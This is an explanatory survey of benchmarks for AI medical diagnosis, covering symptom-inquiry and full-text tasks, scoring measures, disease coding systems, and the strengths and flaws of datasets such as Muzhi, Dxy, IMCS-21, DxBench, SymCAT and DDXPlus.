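# Benchmarks for AI diagnostic dialogue and symptom inquiry: provenance, patient self-report and medical coding

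## What a diagnosis benchmark contains and how it is scored

A medical diagnosis benchmark consists of patient cases with known diagnoses, a task and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to measure how well an AI system can diagnose patients. In 2018 the systems tested were small programs trained on a single dataset, but most are now large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The cases come from hospital records, published case reports, online consultations or software that generates fictional patients, and a benchmark can contain from a few hundred to more than a million cases.

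Medical exam questions, an older kind of test, give the model every fact it needs. Language models now get close to the maximum score on such questions, but those scores are a poor guide to how well they diagnose. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 39 clinical benchmarks in which models reached up to 90% on knowledge questions but only about 45% on practice-based diagnostic tasks. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely and leave out what matters, so whoever is making the diagnosis has to ask for the missing information.

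### One case, two tasks

According to Chouayfati and colleagues, a case must contain at least a chief complaint, the patient's other symptoms and a reference diagnosis. The chief complaint is the patient's own reason for seeking care, and it opens the conversation. The reference diagnosis is the answer key and stays hidden from the system under test. Many datasets also include age, sex, medical history or test results.

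In an invented case, a 34-year-old man writes that he has had a cough for five days. The stored record also lists a fever, shortness of breath, chest pain when he breathes in, and no runny nose. The reference diagnosis is pneumonia.

The cough is an explicit symptom because it appears in the opening self-report, and the other four findings are implicit symptoms because they emerge in the conversation with the doctor. *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) introduced these terms with a dataset now known as Muzhi. *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) labelled each implicit symptom positive, negative or not sure. In its collection of Chinese paediatric consultations, the average self-report contained 1.7 symptoms and the dialogue another 6.6, so most symptoms came up after the opening message.

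In symptom inquiry, the system is given only the cough and must choose what to ask next. It asks about fever, and a simulated patient, a program that looks up answers in the stored case, replies yes. The system asks about a runny nose (no) and then about night sweats, which the record doesn't mention, so the reply is "not sure". It asks about chest pain on breathing in (yes) and then names pneumonia, which ends the conversation as a success. Naming the wrong disease or running out of turns would have ended it as a failure. Liu and colleagues allowed 22 turns. In training, their system gained 44 points for a correct diagnosis and lost 22 for a failure. It also lost one point per turn, to keep conversations short.

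In that early form, a question was just the name of a symptom, but newer benchmarks use ordinary language. In *MedDialBench* (2026), the model questions the patient for up to 20 turns, then must give a specific diagnosis in response to a separate prompt. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), clinicians wrote 333 tasks, gave the system clinical tools and specified topics it must ask about.

In full-text diagnosis, the system reads a written description of the patient and gives a diagnosis without asking questions. For the same man, the description would say that he is 34 and has had a cough for five days, with fever, shortness of breath and chest pain on breathing in, but no runny nose. In *MIMIC-SR-ICD11*, for example, Wu, Wang and Rus (2025) gave general-purpose models a patient narrative and a list of candidate diseases, and told them to rank the ten most likely.

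The two tasks expose different mistakes. A system that has to ask about symptoms may diagnose a common cold because it never asked about chest pain, a mistake that a system given the full paragraph cannot make. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 on four childhood illnesses. A simple classifier was right in 59% of cases when given only the explicit symptoms and in 71% when given the implicit ones too. Their dialogue system, which had to find the implicit symptoms by asking, succeeded in 65% of conversations.

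### The measures

Top-k recall is the share of cases whose correct diagnosis is among the system's first k answers. Suppose a system ranks ten diseases for each of five patients, and the correct disease comes first, second, third and seventh on four of the lists and is missing from the fifth. Top-1 recall is 1/5, or 20%, top-3 recall is 60% and top-10 recall is 80%. Papers also call this measure Hit@k or top-k accuracy. Some also report the median rank, the middle position of the correct answer across all cases, which here is 3. In *RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 reached a top-1 recall of 32.3%, a top-10 recall of 58.9% and a median rank of 5 on 2,185 rare-disease cases.

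The score depends considerably on k. *SymptomAI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini scored 81.6% at k = 5 and 90.0% at k = 10 on 301 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On 1,228 conversations with lay people, the top-5 score was 72.6%, so doubling the length of the list changed the score about as much as switching from polished case reports to ordinary people's words. The score also depends on the number of possible diseases. On a dataset with only five, any system that lists all five has a top-5 recall of 100%.

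Macro-F1 guards against a different distortion. For each disease, precision is the share of the system's predictions of that disease that are right, and recall is the share of that disease's cases that the system finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all diseases, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Suppose 100 people have a cough, 90 of them from a cold and 10 from pneumonia. System A answers "cold" every time. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for colds and 0 for pneumonia, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47. System B correctly diagnoses 80 of the colds and 8 of the pneumonias, and gives the other 12 patients the wrong one of the two diagnoses. Its accuracy is slightly lower, at 88%, but its F1 is 0.93 for colds and 0.57 for pneumonia, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.75.

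Macro-F1 can fall as top-k recall rises. In tests by Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a recall of 66.1% and a macro-F1 of 32.6% with three answers per case. With ten answers, its recall rose to 83.8% and its macro-F1 fell to 16.9%. Each case has one primary diagnosis, so at least nine of the ten answers are wrong, which lowers precision if every answer counts as a prediction.

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings. Doctors usually reason with such a list until tests establish the diagnosis. A benchmark that includes a reference list can score the system's whole list against it. Suppose the reference list for the man with the cough is pneumonia, acute bronchitis, influenza and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), and the system lists pneumonia, acute bronchitis and the common cold. Two of the four reference diseases appear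 in the system's list, so recall is 50%. Two of the system's three answers are on the reference list, so precision is 67%, and the F1 is 57%.

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) scores differentials this way, after dropping any disease with a probability of 1% or less. The true disease can rank low even in a good differential. One of the dataset's computer-generated patients is a 79-year-old woman with chest pain and a collapsed lung. In her reference differential, unstable angina, a heart condition, ranks first at 26%, and the collapsed lung ranks last of seven at 6%. A doctor who reviewed the case found this sensible, since a woman of that age with chest pain on exertion needs careful questions about her heart. One system trained only to name the true disease put it first for 99.2% of patients but had a differential F1 of 31.3%. When trained on the full differentials instead,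 the same system reached an F1 of 78.2%. A system can thus have a near-perfect top-1 score while hardly considering the alternatives. *DDXPlus* also grades each disease by severity, and *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) uses the dataset to score how well a system rules severe diseases in or out.

The number of turns measures how long the system takes. If it asks the man with the cough four questions, a second patient seven and a third ten, the average is seven. Counting rules differ, and Fansi Tchango and colleagues include the opening complaint, which would make the first count five. A low number may mean efficient or careless questioning, so researchers often also report symptom recall, the share of the implicit symptoms that the system uncovers. The man's record has four implicit symptoms, counting the absent runny nose. The system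 uncovered three but never asked about shortness of breath, so its recall is 75%.

Results from Chen, Li and colleagues in 2022 show why it is useful to measure both diagnostic accuracy and the share of implicit symptoms uncovered. One system averaged 1.78 turns and named the right disease half the time, but it uncovered only 6.7% of the implicit symptoms, so it was mostly guessing from the opening complaint. The most accurate system averaged 6.99 turns, uncovered 29.5% and was right in 55.6% of cases. Chouayfati and colleagues propose a stricter rule that credits a correct diagnosis only when the system has also asked about enough of the relevant symptoms.

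### The classifications

Automatic scoring requires a rule for deciding whether "chest infection" and "pneumonia" count as the same diagnosis. Several datasets therefore link their terms to a standard classification or vocabulary, which is called ontology alignment.

The World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which assigns codes to diagnoses. Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, is M31.6 in the tenth revision, ICD-10. ICD-11 is the newer version. Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM) catalogues human genes and genetic disorders, and Orphanet is a database of rare diseases with its own code for each. Both OMIM and Orphanet also record which signs and symptoms go with which disease.

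The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) codes signs and symptoms. It arranges more than 17,000 of them in a hierarchy from broad to specific, and researchers use it mainly for genetic and rare diseases. SNOMED CT is a general clinical vocabulary that covers symptoms, diseases and procedures. For Muzhi, medical experts used it to link a parent's phrase such as "temperature between 37.5 and 37.7" to the standard term "low-grade fever". The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) joins more than 200 such vocabularies, including ICD-10. It gives each concept a single identifier, so a lay expression and a technical term for the same symptom can share a code.

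### A comparison of eleven datasets

In an appendix to their November 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues compare ten earlier datasets with their own. They place seven under symptom inquiry. Muzhi and DX are small sets of Chinese consultations about a few illnesses. DDXPlus and NLICE contain computer-generated patients. RareBench covers rare diseases, SDBench reveals a case step by step and puts a price on every test, and Open-XDDx pairs narratives with experts' explanations. The paper places the other three, MSDiagnosis, CMEMR and Haodf, under full-text diagnosis. The first two are drawn from Chinese medical records, and Haodf is a set of Chinese online consultations. Wu and colleagues' own dataset, MIMIC-SR-ICD11, also belongs in this second group and consists of English hospital notes rewritten as first-person accounts.

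| Dataset | Cases | Diseases | Real | General | Self-report | Free text | Ontology | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzhi | 710 | 4 | no | no | yes | yes | no | Chinese |
| DX | 527 | 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | Chinese |
| DDXPlus | 1,300,000 | 49 | no | no | no | no | no | English |
| NLICE | 1,000,000 | 55 | no | no | no | no | no | English |
| RareBench | 2,185 | 421 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | Chinese, English |
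| MSDiagnosis | 2,225 | not given | yes | yes | no | yes | no | Chinese |
| Haodf | 29,326 | 190 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | Chinese |
| SDBench | 304 | not given | yes | yes | no | yes | no | English |
| Open-XDDx | 570 | not given | no | yes | no | yes | no | English |
| CMEMR | 10,450 | not given | yes | yes | no | yes | no | Chinese |
| MIMIC-SR-ICD11 | 119,178 | 118 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | English |

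"Real" means the data come from real-world sources, "general" means the dataset covers a broad range of medicine, and "free text" means the input is ordinary prose rather than a form with fixed fields. The entries come from Wu and colleagues, and some do not match the original papers.

The datasets range from 304 cases to 1.3 million, and the two computer-generated sets supply 93% of the cases in the table. Size is a poor guide to how many diseases a dataset covers. RareBench has about five cases per disease, while DDXPlus has more than 26,000. Some evaluations use only a small part of a dataset. *H-DDx* (2025) tests models on 730 DDXPlus cases, chosen to preserve the mix of diseases and limit the cost. Wu and colleagues ran commercial models on 1,514 of their own 119,178 cases; a single pass with GPT-5 cost more than $40.

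The division by task is also imprecise. RareBench's main diagnostic task does not test symptom inquiry, because the model receives all the patient's findings at once and asks no questions.

The yes-or-no columns are harder to interpret because each mark combines several facts. "Real" can refer to at least four things: the encounter, the text, the questions and the diagnosis. MIMIC-SR-ICD11 has a "yes" in this column. Its patients did go to hospital, and its diagnoses come from the hospital's own codes, but OpenAI's language model gpt-4o-mini wrote the text that the tested system reads, and nobody asks any questions. The "yes" under "self-report" refers to this machine-written text.

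In an online consultation, the parent's message and the doctor's questions may both be authentic, but the diagnosis is the opinion of a doctor who never examined the child. The questions are authentic only while the tested system repeats what the original doctor asked. If it asks anything else, the simulated patient answers "not sure", even if the real parent could have answered easily. Hospital diagnoses also vary in reliability, so Chouayfati and colleagues label each one by its origin and separate confirmed discharge diagnoses from preliminary ones made in the emergency department.

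The table's "Ontology" column should be split into at least two, one for symptoms and one for diagnoses. Only two datasets have a "yes" in it, and it means something different for each. Wu and colleagues linked their diagnoses to ICD-11 and left the symptoms as prose. The public cases in RareBench list the patient's signs and symptoms alongside diagnoses coded in OMIM or Orphanet. A single column also can't accurately describe a dataset that codes symptoms but not diagnoses, since "yes" would hide the missing disease codes and "no" would hide the symptom codes.

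## Dialogue sets taken from online consultations

Muzhi dates from 2018 and is the oldest dataset in the comparison above. It is named after Baidu Muzhi, a Chinese website where people ask doctors medical questions. Liu and colleagues turned 710 consultations from the site's paediatric department into test cases, and later researchers copied their format. Dxy, IMCS-21 and DxBench use it for other online consultations, and GMD-12 uses it for hospital records.

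### From a parent's message to a test case

Consultations on the site began with a self-report. In one, a parent wrote that a baby had phlegm in the throat and watery diarrhoea, and asked which medicine to give. The doctor asked whether the baby had a cough or diarrhoea now, and the parent reported diarrhoea but no cough. The doctor then asked whether the baby choked on milk, and the parent said he sometimes vomited it. The doctor's final diagnosis in each consultation became the reference diagnosis.

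Liu and colleagues chose four conditions: infantile diarrhoea (200 cases), bronchitis (200), upper respiratory infection (160) and functional dyspepsia, a form of chronic indigestion (150). Three annotators, one with a medical background, marked every phrase that described a symptom by labelling each Chinese character as the beginning of such a phrase, inside one, or neither. They also labelled each symptom true if the child had it and false if not.

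At least two annotators marked each record, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 71% for the self-reports and 67% for the conversations. A kappa of 0% means agreement no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement, so the symptom lists contain a fair amount of human judgement.

Linking these phrases to SNOMED CT left 144 distinct symptoms. Liu and colleagues kept the 67 that occurred at least ten times, to limit the number of questions a system could choose from. The 77 they dropped were rarer, and rare symptoms are sometimes the most informative for diagnosis.

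Each finished case has four parts: the disease, the explicit symptoms, the implicit symptoms and a request for a diagnosis. For the baby, phlegm and diarrhoea are explicit, while vomiting and the absence of a cough are implicit. The case omits that the diarrhoea was watery and the vomiting occasional, and it replaces the parent's question about medicine with a request for a diagnosis. On average, a case has about 2.4 explicit and 3.3 implicit symptoms.

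### The disputed "real" entry

Wu and colleagues mark Muzhi "no" and Dxy "yes" under "real", and describe Dxy as a move away from "curated toy dialogues" to real consultations. The Muzhi entry is wrong, because Liu and colleagues state that each Muzhi case derives from "one real world patient record", and the records came from a working medical website.

Other researchers who used the data agree. *"My nose is running." "Are you also coughing?"* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which introduced GMD-12, describes both Muzhi and Dxy as data crawled directly from online healthcare communities. *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2024) states that both datasets are based on real consultations.

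The mistake may go back to the paper that introduced Dxy, *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The paper discussed Muzhi together with a 2016 project that used computer-generated patients, and described the data from both as "simulated or simplified", although only "simplified" fits Muzhi.

Xu and colleagues point out that Muzhi contains only the extracted symptoms and diseases, without the conversations, and they built Dxy partly to fill that gap. The "yes" that Wu and colleagues give Muzhi under "free text" is therefore doubtful too. Dxy's "yes" is also open to question, because although Xu and colleagues kept the original messages, Liu, Cheng and colleagues report that the released versions of such datasets leave out the dialogue for privacy reasons. Wu and colleagues also criticise Dxy in their introduction for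 reducing symptoms to categories, which is hard to reconcile with a "yes" for free text.

A more accurate entry for Muzhi would record a real encounter, a diagnosis from an online doctor and no free text. The doctor's questions were also real, but the dataset keeps them only as a list of the symptoms that came up.

### The simulated patient

Muzhi's simulated patient answers "true" or "false" when the record shows whether the child has a symptom, and "not sure" when the record doesn't mention it.

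The third reply is a problem because the record contains only what the parent volunteered and what came up in the conversation with the original doctor. A system that asks a better question than the doctor did therefore gets no information and uses up a turn.

The reward scheme makes this worse. It gives +44 for success, −22 for failure and −1 per turn, and in training Liu and colleagues also discounted future rewards by 10% per turn. A system with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 × 44 − 0.4 × 22 = 17.6 points by diagnosing at once. Asking first loses a point and shrinks the later reward by a tenth, so a question is worthwhile only if it raises the average chance of a correct diagnosis to about 65%. A question that will probably get "not sure" can rarely do that, so the system learns to stop early.

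For Dxy, Xu and colleagues kept the values of 44 and 22 but applied the one-point penalty only to questions about symptoms that were not recorded. Under that rule, a system loses no points for repeating the original doctor's questions and loses one point each time it departs from them.

### The first results

The overall results from 2018 hide large differences between diseases. These are the accuracies of the simple classifier that Liu and colleagues trained, first on the explicit symptoms alone and then on all recorded symptoms:

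| Disease | Explicit only | Explicit and implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Infantile diarrhoea | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Bronchitis | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Upper respiratory infection | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Functional dyspepsia | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| All four | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The conversation helped most with bronchitis and made little difference for diarrhoea, presumably because parents mention diarrhoea in their first message. Even with every recorded symptom available, accuracy on dyspepsia stayed close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four diseases. The overall accuracy of 71% thus combines reliable results on two diseases with poor results on the other two. The test set had only 142 cases.

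The learned dialogue system diagnosed correctly in 65% of 5,000 simulated conversations and took 5.1 turns on average. A system with handwritten rules reached 23%, and one that chose its actions at random reached 6%. The learned system closed half of the 12-point gap in accuracy between diagnosis from the opening message alone and diagnosis from the whole record.

### The later datasets

| Dataset | Source | Cases | Diseases | Symptoms | Test cases |
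|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzhi | Baidu Muzhi website | 710 | 4 | 67 | 142 |
| Dxy | dxy.com website | 527 | 5 | 41 | 104 |
| GMD-12 | hospital records | 2,374 | 12 | 118 | not given |
| IMCS-21 | Baidu Muzhi website | 4,116 | 10 | 331 | 811 |
| DxBench | collection of online dialogues | 1,148 | 461 | 5,038 | 1,148 |

Dxy covers allergic rhinitis, upper respiratory infection, pneumonia, hand-foot-and-mouth disease and childhood diarrhoea, with 100 to 122 cases of each. Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked the symptoms. The website assigned the diagnoses automatically, so the accuracy of the reference diagnoses depends on the site's labelling.

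For GMD-12, Liu, Cheng and colleagues started from 17,000 patient records from several hospitals and kept the 12 most frequent diseases. A program extracted the symptoms and diagnoses, and three experts checked the standardised terms. The diagnoses come from doctors who saw the patients in person, which is an advantage over the websites, but the source is medical records rather than chats. An implicit symptom in GMD-12 is one that the researchers hold back at the start.

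The same paper includes a rare direct comparison of data quality. Three doctors read 200 cases from each of three datasets and rated how well the listed symptoms supported the diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 2. Dxy and Muzhi, which come from online chats, scored 1.54 and 1.60. GMD-12, which comes from hospital records, scored only slightly higher, at 1.65.

IMCS-21 also uses consultations from the Muzhi website, but it covers more diseases and is more carefully annotated. Chen, Li and colleagues recruited medical students as annotators, who reached a kappa of 93% on the symptom labels. The students also wrote a short medical report on each consultation, including a diagnosis, without seeing the reference diagnosis. In 84.7% of the reports, the diagnosis matched the reference or contained its key terms. The share was 98.1% for jaundice and 65.6% for the common cold.

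Those figures show roughly how well a careful human reader can diagnose from the full conversation. They also show a weakness in the answer key, whose ten "diseases" include fever, cough, diarrhoea and constipation, which are symptoms of other diseases on the list. A system that answers "cold" for a child whose reference diagnosis is "cough" is marked wrong. A classifier given every recorded symptom reached 70.6%, against 55.6% for the best system that had to ask about symptoms.

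DxBench was built to cover a wider range of diseases than earlier datasets. Chen, Gui and colleagues took 3,121 dialogues with clear diagnoses from MedDialog, a large collection of real doctor-patient conversations. They used GPT-4 to extract the symptoms and then refined the set by hand to 1,148 cases from 15 medical departments. The cases cover 461 diseases, an average of about 2.5 cases per disease.

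The test is easier than the number of diseases suggests, because each case comes with three candidate diagnoses, one of them correct. Guessing gives 33% accuracy, compared with 25% on Muzhi and 20% on Dxy. In the same paper, DiagnosisGPT, the language model that Chen, Gui and colleagues trained, scored 64.5% with the three candidates and 44.2% when it had to choose from a database of 9,604 diseases.

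### How much "not sure" distorts the scores

"Not sure" is a very common reply. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Towards Causality-Aware Inferring* that only 8.5% of the possible symptoms in a Muzhi case have a yes-or-no answer, and 11.6% in a Dxy case. Those shares include the explicit symptoms, which the system already knows. Without them, an average Muzhi case has about 3.3 answers among some 65 remaining symptoms, so a question about one of these picked at random would get "not sure" about 95% of the time.

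Real parents are far less uncertain. An average IMCS-21 conversation adds 6.6 symptoms to the self-report, and the annotators labelled only one of them (about 15%) "not sure", although doctors naturally choose questions that parents can answer. IMCS-21 also distinguishes symptoms that parents are unsure about from those that nobody mentioned, for which its simulated patient returns "unknown".

A system can score well on diagnosis while asking poor questions, because most questions don't match any implicit symptom. Xu and colleagues compared three systems on Dxy. The basic one, built on the method from the Muzhi paper, diagnosed 73.1% of cases correctly, and 11% of its questions matched an implicit symptom. Their own system diagnosed 74.0% correctly, and 27% of its questions matched. On 104 test cases, the difference in accuracy is one patient. The third system, adapted from general task-oriented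 dialogue, matched an implicit symptom with 25% of its questions but diagnosed only 28.5% of cases correctly. Three people with medical backgrounds tried all three systems and rated the basic one's questions the least sensible.

In one example of this from the same paper, a parent reports that a baby vomited last night. The basic system asks about diarrhoea, a runny nose and phlegm, then asks about phlegm again, and gets "not sure" three times. The improved system asks about fever, loss of appetite and bloating, and learns that the baby has the last two. Both systems then diagnose dyspepsia, so they would get the same score if only accuracy were measured.

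Better questioning also improves diagnostic accuracy surprisingly little on Muzhi. In tests by Liu, Cheng and colleagues, the system of Xu and colleagues found 13% of the symptoms and diagnosed 73% of cases correctly, while Liu and Cheng's own system found 67% and diagnosed 76% correctly. They suggest that Muzhi's diseases are too similar to tell apart, and give bronchitis and infantile diarrhoea as an example. This is a poor example, because those are the two diseases that the 2018 classifier identified more than 90% of the time. More likely, the recorded symptoms give too little information to identify dyspepsia and upper respiratory infection, however many of them a system finds.

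Some systems do well by predicting what the original doctor asked. Hou, Cen and colleagues (2023) built one called MTDiag, which is separate from the 2026 project of the same name by Chouayfati and colleagues. They trained it to predict which symptoms appear in the rest of the original dialogue, and counted any symptom outside the record as a wrong prediction. When the reply is "not sure", the system moves on to the next most probable symptom.

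On Muzhi, MTDiag uncovered 79.4% of the implicit symptoms and reached 75.9% accuracy. It asked 17.9 questions per case, out of a maximum of 20. Since a Muzhi case has only 3.3 implicit symptoms, roughly 15 of those questions must have gone unanswered. On Dxy, it reached 85.4% accuracy with 12.5 questions per case. These results were strong for 2023, but they partly measure how well a system can reconstruct an interview that someone else conducted.

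Symptom recall would be a useful check on such behaviour, but the published figures are inconsistent. Liu, Cheng and colleagues report a recall of 4% for the basic 2018 method on Muzhi, while Hou, Cen and colleagues report 30.1%. Both report an accuracy of 65%.

The most direct test is to fill in the missing answers and see whether the scores change. Lin and colleagues built a simulated patient that fills them in. When a system asks about an unrecorded symptom, the program searches for other patients with the same disease whose records mention it. It picks one, favouring those with similar symptoms, and copies the answer.

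To check the method, they hid the implicit symptoms of known cases and had the program supply them. It got 62% of the hidden answers right in Muzhi and 66% in Dxy. The original simulated patient scored zero because it can only reply "not sure". Six doctors who questioned both versions found the new one more natural and its answers more consistent with the disease.

The basic 2018 method had an accuracy of 65% on Muzhi with the original simulated patient and 84.5% with the new one. On Dxy, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 93.2%. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different papers and implementations. The gain was smaller in a harder test, in which the simulated patient used for training drew only on the training records and the one used for testing drew on all records. Accuracy in that test was 69.7% on Muzhi and 88.0% on Dxy.

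These higher scores are flawed too, because the program copies answers only from patients with the same disease, so its replies contain hints about the correct diagnosis. With every symptom filled in, a classifier by Lin and colleagues correctly diagnosed 97.2% of Muzhi cases. In 2018, accuracy was only 71% using everything the real parents and doctors had said. Some of the missing answers would surely have helped, but such a large increase is hard to explain without the hints.

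The "not sure" problem makes the scores a poor measure of questioning skill, but its exact size is unknown. The original simulated patient does not answer some questions that a parent could, and the repaired one reveals part of the solution. Measuring the effect properly would require asking the original families or running the systems with new patients.

### Language models on the same cases

By 2024, researchers were testing general-purpose language models on these datasets. The models had no training on the specific cases and could ask about anything. Chen, Gui and colleagues allowed up to five questions and compared the accuracy with and without them. The results, in per cent, are now history:

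| Model | Muzhi, without / with questions | Dxy, without / with | DxBench, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2 / 57.7 | 62.5 / 65.4 | 60.1 / 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63.4 / 64.8 | 62.5 / 73.1 | 59.4 / 62.1 |
| DiagnosisGPT | 62.0 / 65.5 | 60.5 / 75.4 | 56.9 / 64.5 |
| MTDiag (2023 system) | – / 72.6 | – / 76.1 | – |

GPT-4 asked fewer than one question per case on all three datasets, so its scores mostly reflect the opening complaint. Without asking questions, it scored 59.2% on Muzhi, the same as the simple classifier in 2018 with the same information. Claude 3 Opus asked 1.8 questions on average. Its questions helped a great deal on Dxy but very little on Muzhi, which fits the earlier evidence that Muzhi's records contain little useful information beyond the opening complaint.

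MTDiag had been trained on cases from the same datasets as the test cases, with the same few diseases and recorded symptoms. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had not, so MTDiag's lead doesn't show that it was better at diagnosis.

Chen, Gui and colleagues also used a different simulated patient, GPT-4, which they allowed to answer only "yes" or "no". This removes the "not sure" reply, so a system that asks about a symptom missing from the record gets a definite answer that the record doesn't support.

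In *DDO* (2025), Jia, Jia and colleagues tested a language model combined with a small trained program that proposes questions. They used Dxy, GMD-12 and CMD, which has 5,200 hospital cases covering 27 diseases. Limited to ten questions per case, their system was more accurate than the other language-model methods and about as accurate as the best specialised systems, and it needed much less training.

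Jia and colleagues recognised that many questions concern symptoms the record doesn't mention. They inferred the simulated patient's answers to these from the correct diagnosis, on the assumption that a patient probably has the symptoms typical of the disease and probably doesn't have those uncommon in it. This makes every patient a textbook case for undocumented symptoms, and the replies point to the correct diagnosis even more directly than those of Lin and colleagues' program.

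It also complicates the comparison with older systems. Jia and colleagues took MTDiag's results from the 2023 paper, in which the simulated patient still answered "not sure". The two systems therefore questioned different simulated patients, even though the cases had the same names and diagnoses.

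## Synthetic patients generated from medical knowledge bases

Synthetic patients are usually generated from a knowledge base, a table that lists the symptoms of each disease and how often they occur. A program picks a disease, draws symptoms from the table and stores the result as a case. Because the program generates the patient, it can answer any question about them, which avoids the "not sure" replies that distort scores on Muzhi and Dxy. It can produce as many cases as researchers want, but the patients are only as realistic as the table and the rules for drawing from it.

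### SymCAT

SymCAT is a symptom-checking website whose makers estimated disease probabilities from hundreds of thousands of patient records. It covers 801 diseases and 474 symptoms. *Efficient Symptom Inquiring and Diagnosis via Adaptive Alignment* (Yuan and Yu, 2021) describes how researchers generate synthetic patients from it. A program picks a disease, each with equal probability, and then decides at random whether the patient has each of its symptoms. If SymCAT gives cough a probability of 40% for a disease, each patient with that disease has a 40% chance of coughing, whatever other symptoms they have. One of the patient's symptoms becomes the self-report, and the tested system has to ask about the rest.

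These patients have only about three symptoms each, which is too few to recognise some diseases. Yuan and Yu give the example of oesophageal cancer, for which SymCAT lists vague symptoms such as fatigue and vomiting, with very low probabilities. A patient with only one or two of these symptoms could have any of a large number of illnesses. Such patients are common when the probabilities are low. If a disease had five symptoms, each with a probability of 20%, about three-quarters of its patients would have one symptom or none.

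In *NLICE*, Al-Ars, Agba and colleagues (2024) tested naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each symptom as an independent clue, on SymCAT patients. It correctly diagnosed 58.8% of them, and 83.4% when every patient had at least five symptoms.

Nesterov, Ibragimov and colleagues (2022), in *NeuralSympCheck*, compared a system that asks questions with classifiers that either see only the opening symptoms or see everything. These are the top-1 accuracies, in per cent:

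| Diseases | Opening symptoms only | With questions | All symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 46.7 | 63.2 | 82.6 |
| 300 | 41.1 | 54.8 | 78.4 |
| 400 | 36.3 | 49.8 | 74.4 |

Even with every symptom available, the classifier was wrong for about one patient in six when there were 200 possible diseases, and one in four when there were 400. Results from different papers are hard to compare because each team generates its own patients from SymCAT. Nesterov and colleagues could not find the code behind earlier versions, so they rebuilt it from written descriptions. REFUEL, an older method, scored 54.8% on 200 diseases in the results they cite, but 60.0% when Yuan and Yu rebuilt it and tested it on their own set of 200 diseases.

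### How the DDXPlus generator works

Fansi Tchango and colleagues created DDXPlus partly to fix these faults. Their knowledge base belongs to Dialogue Health Technologies, a telemedicine company whose doctors compiled it from more than 20,000 medical papers. It covers 440 diseases, and the dataset uses the 49 associated with cough, sore throat or breathing problems. Patients have on average ten symptoms and 3.5 antecedents, which are items of medical history or risk factors such as smoking. A system can ask where it hurts and get several places in one answer, whereas a system built on SymCAT has to ask about the arm, the ankle and every other place separately. The dataset also gives each disease an ICD-10 code.

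The generator follows this formula:

p(age, sex, geo, d, E) = p(age, sex, geo) × p(d | age, sex, geo) × p(E | d, age, sex)

Here d is the disease, E is the patient's set of symptoms and antecedents, and geo is the patient's home region or recent travel destination. The vertical bar means "given". The generator therefore creates a person, assigns them a disease and then samples the symptoms and antecedents that go with it.

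Ages and sexes follow census figures for New York State from 2010 to 2015, and the generator treats age, sex and region as independent. A quarter of patients have recently travelled, and each of 11 world regions is an equally likely destination, so a patient is as likely to have visited West Africa as Europe. The data therefore lack the real travel patterns that help a doctor judge how likely an imported infection is.

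The generator bases the probability of each disease on its incidence, the rate of new cases. For eight diseases, including anaemia and tuberculosis, the knowledge base lacks some incidence rates, so the generator uses prevalence, the share of people who have the disease at a given time. This overrepresents long illnesses, because a disease that lasts ten years has a prevalence about ten times its yearly incidence.

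Fansi Tchango and colleagues then raised every rate below 10% to 10% and lowered every rate above 100% to 100%. (A rate of 200% means people catch the disease twice a year on average.) Without the upper limit, three conditions would have supplied more than half the patients, and without the lower limit, some diseases would hardly have appeared. But the limits remove most of the difference between common and rare diseases. If one illness strikes everyone twice a year and another strikes one person in 10,000, the real ratio of 20,000 to 1 becomes 10 to 1 in the generator. Doctors rely heavily on that difference, and it also determines how often a predicted diagnosis would be right in a clinic.

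For the findings, the generator multiplies separate probabilities:

p(E | d, age, sex) = p(e₁ | d, age, sex) × p(e₂ | d, age, sex) × …

This is conditional independence, which means that once the disease, age and sex are fixed, having one symptom doesn't make another more or less likely. The knowledge base specifies some exceptions, such as the location of a pain, which depends on there being a pain.

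In real patients, symptoms occur in groups. Suppose 80% of people with influenza have a fever and 50% have chills. If the generator samples these symptoms independently, 10% of them will have chills without a fever, although in reality the two usually occur together. Independent sampling also removes the difference between mild and severe cases. A real patient with severe pneumonia tends to have several serious signs at once, but the generator distributes those signs among patients at random. One sample patient, a man with a severe allergic reaction, has a rash on both upper arms, the mouth, the front of the throat and the right ankle, because the generator selected each location separately.

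Some findings, such as pain intensity, use a scale from 0 to 10. The knowledge base gives only an average for each disease, age and sex, so the generator picks a random value within three points of it. If the average is 7, every patient has a value from 4 to 10. Real pain varies more widely, and no real disease has such a sharp cut-off.

### The program that writes the differential

The reference differential comes from a commercial rule-based program that Dialogue Health Technologies used in its telemedicine service. In normal use, the program asks questions to rule out as many diseases as possible, then asks about the most dangerous ones that remain, and finally about the patient's risk factors. The company tested the program on real patients and compared the program's differentials with those of doctors who had not seen its findings.

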